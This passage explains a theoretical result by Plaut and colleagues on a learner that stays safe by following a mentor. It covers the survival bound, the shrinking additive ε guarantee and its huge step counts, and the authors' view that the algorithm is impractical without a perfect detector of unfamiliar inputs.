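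The proof relies on the learner never observing its chances of catastrophe. Because those chances cannot affect what the learner does, a single run satisfies the survival bound for every set of chances that meets the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues use this to bound the gap, at each step, between the learner's and the mentor's probabilities of being in any given set of states. The guarantee is additive, and its ε shrinks as the run gets longer. Even when one number describes each situation, reducing ε to one in a billion would take on the order of 10³⁶ steps.

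Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because building the finite set of policies takes a lot of computation and the learner has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. In a real system, that measurement would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.
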